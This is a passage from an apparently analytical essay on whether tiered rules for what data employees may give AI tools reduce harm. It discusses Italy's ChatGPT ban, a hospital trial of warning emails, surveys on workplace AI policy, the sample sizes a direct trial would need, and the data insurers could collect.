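The answer might be different for salary files or patient records. If Lu is £1,000 and La is £100, £2 of saved time hardly matters and the threshold returns to almost 28%. This supports tiering, because a single rule for all data would be too strict for price lists or too loose for salary files. It is also why a firm should estimate the losses separately for each level.

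Italy's ban on ChatGPT gives one estimate of how much work is lost when access is restricted. *Beyond Code* found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change. *Beyond Code* used only one week of data for this estimate to limit the effect of people getting round the ban. But an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper found that the jump in VPN searches faded within days, so some developers may have regained access within that week. The loss would probably be greater today, because assistants can do much more of a programmer's work than ChatGPT could in 2023.

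### Has anyone tested tiering directly?

There seems to be no published trial that introduced AI tiers in some teams or organisations but not others and compared the harm. There also seems to be no published study that compared harm before and after an organisation introduced tiers.

The closest controlled trial concerns hospital records, not AI. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees whom a large academic medical centre's monitoring system caught opening patients' records without permission in 2018. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them the night they were caught, but not to the other 225. By the end of July, four of the warned employees (2%) had opened records without permission again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

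That is a very large effect, and the outcome is closer to harm than an AI alert is, because the hospital later verified that each case was a real privacy breach. The result suggests that access rules work much better when someone notices a violation and tells the employee quickly. But everyone in the trial worked under the same access rules, so the trial can't show whether those rules reduced harm. It also followed only people the hospital had already caught, and a warned employee might have asked a colleague to look instead. The paper calls the trial nonrandomised, although it says the hospital chose at random which employees to warn. Culbertson worked at Protenus, which sells patient-privacy monitoring.

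Studies of AI policies have measured things other than harm. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work. Knowledge of how ChatGPT handles data was low overall, but people whose employers had AI policies knew more and used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks. The type of policy made no detectable difference to how they used it. The survey didn't measure leaks, and because it included only ChatGPT users, it missed anyone who had stopped because of a ban. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) interviewed people about critical infrastructure, and they saw approved tools as a practical way to curb shadow AI without suppressing productivity. Their opinion was informed, but the study didn't measure whether approved tools had that effect.

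A direct trial of tiering would be difficult because serious harm is rare. Suppose one organisation in 100 has a serious AI disclosure each year and tiering halves that risk. A one-year trial would need about 4,700 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. No single employer could run it, and few organisations would let a researcher decide at random whether they can use tiering to protect their data.

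Insurers are better placed to collect the evidence. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan has compared customers' answers about their security controls with its own data on cyber claims, according to Computer Weekly. A similar study of AI tiers could include organisations that never made a claim, which IBM's study can't do. Insurers could ask about tiers when a customer applies for cover, before anyone knows whether there will be a breach.

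An insurer would have to ask specific questions. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concludes that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one. In the studies it reviewed, multifactor authentication cut the risk to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, yet it was the least effective of 11 controls when Marsh compared whole organisations. The insurer should therefore ask which data each AI tool may handle, whether software enforces that limit and how many people have exceptions. Insurance claims would still miss any disclosure that nobody noticed, but they would record losses rather than broken rules.
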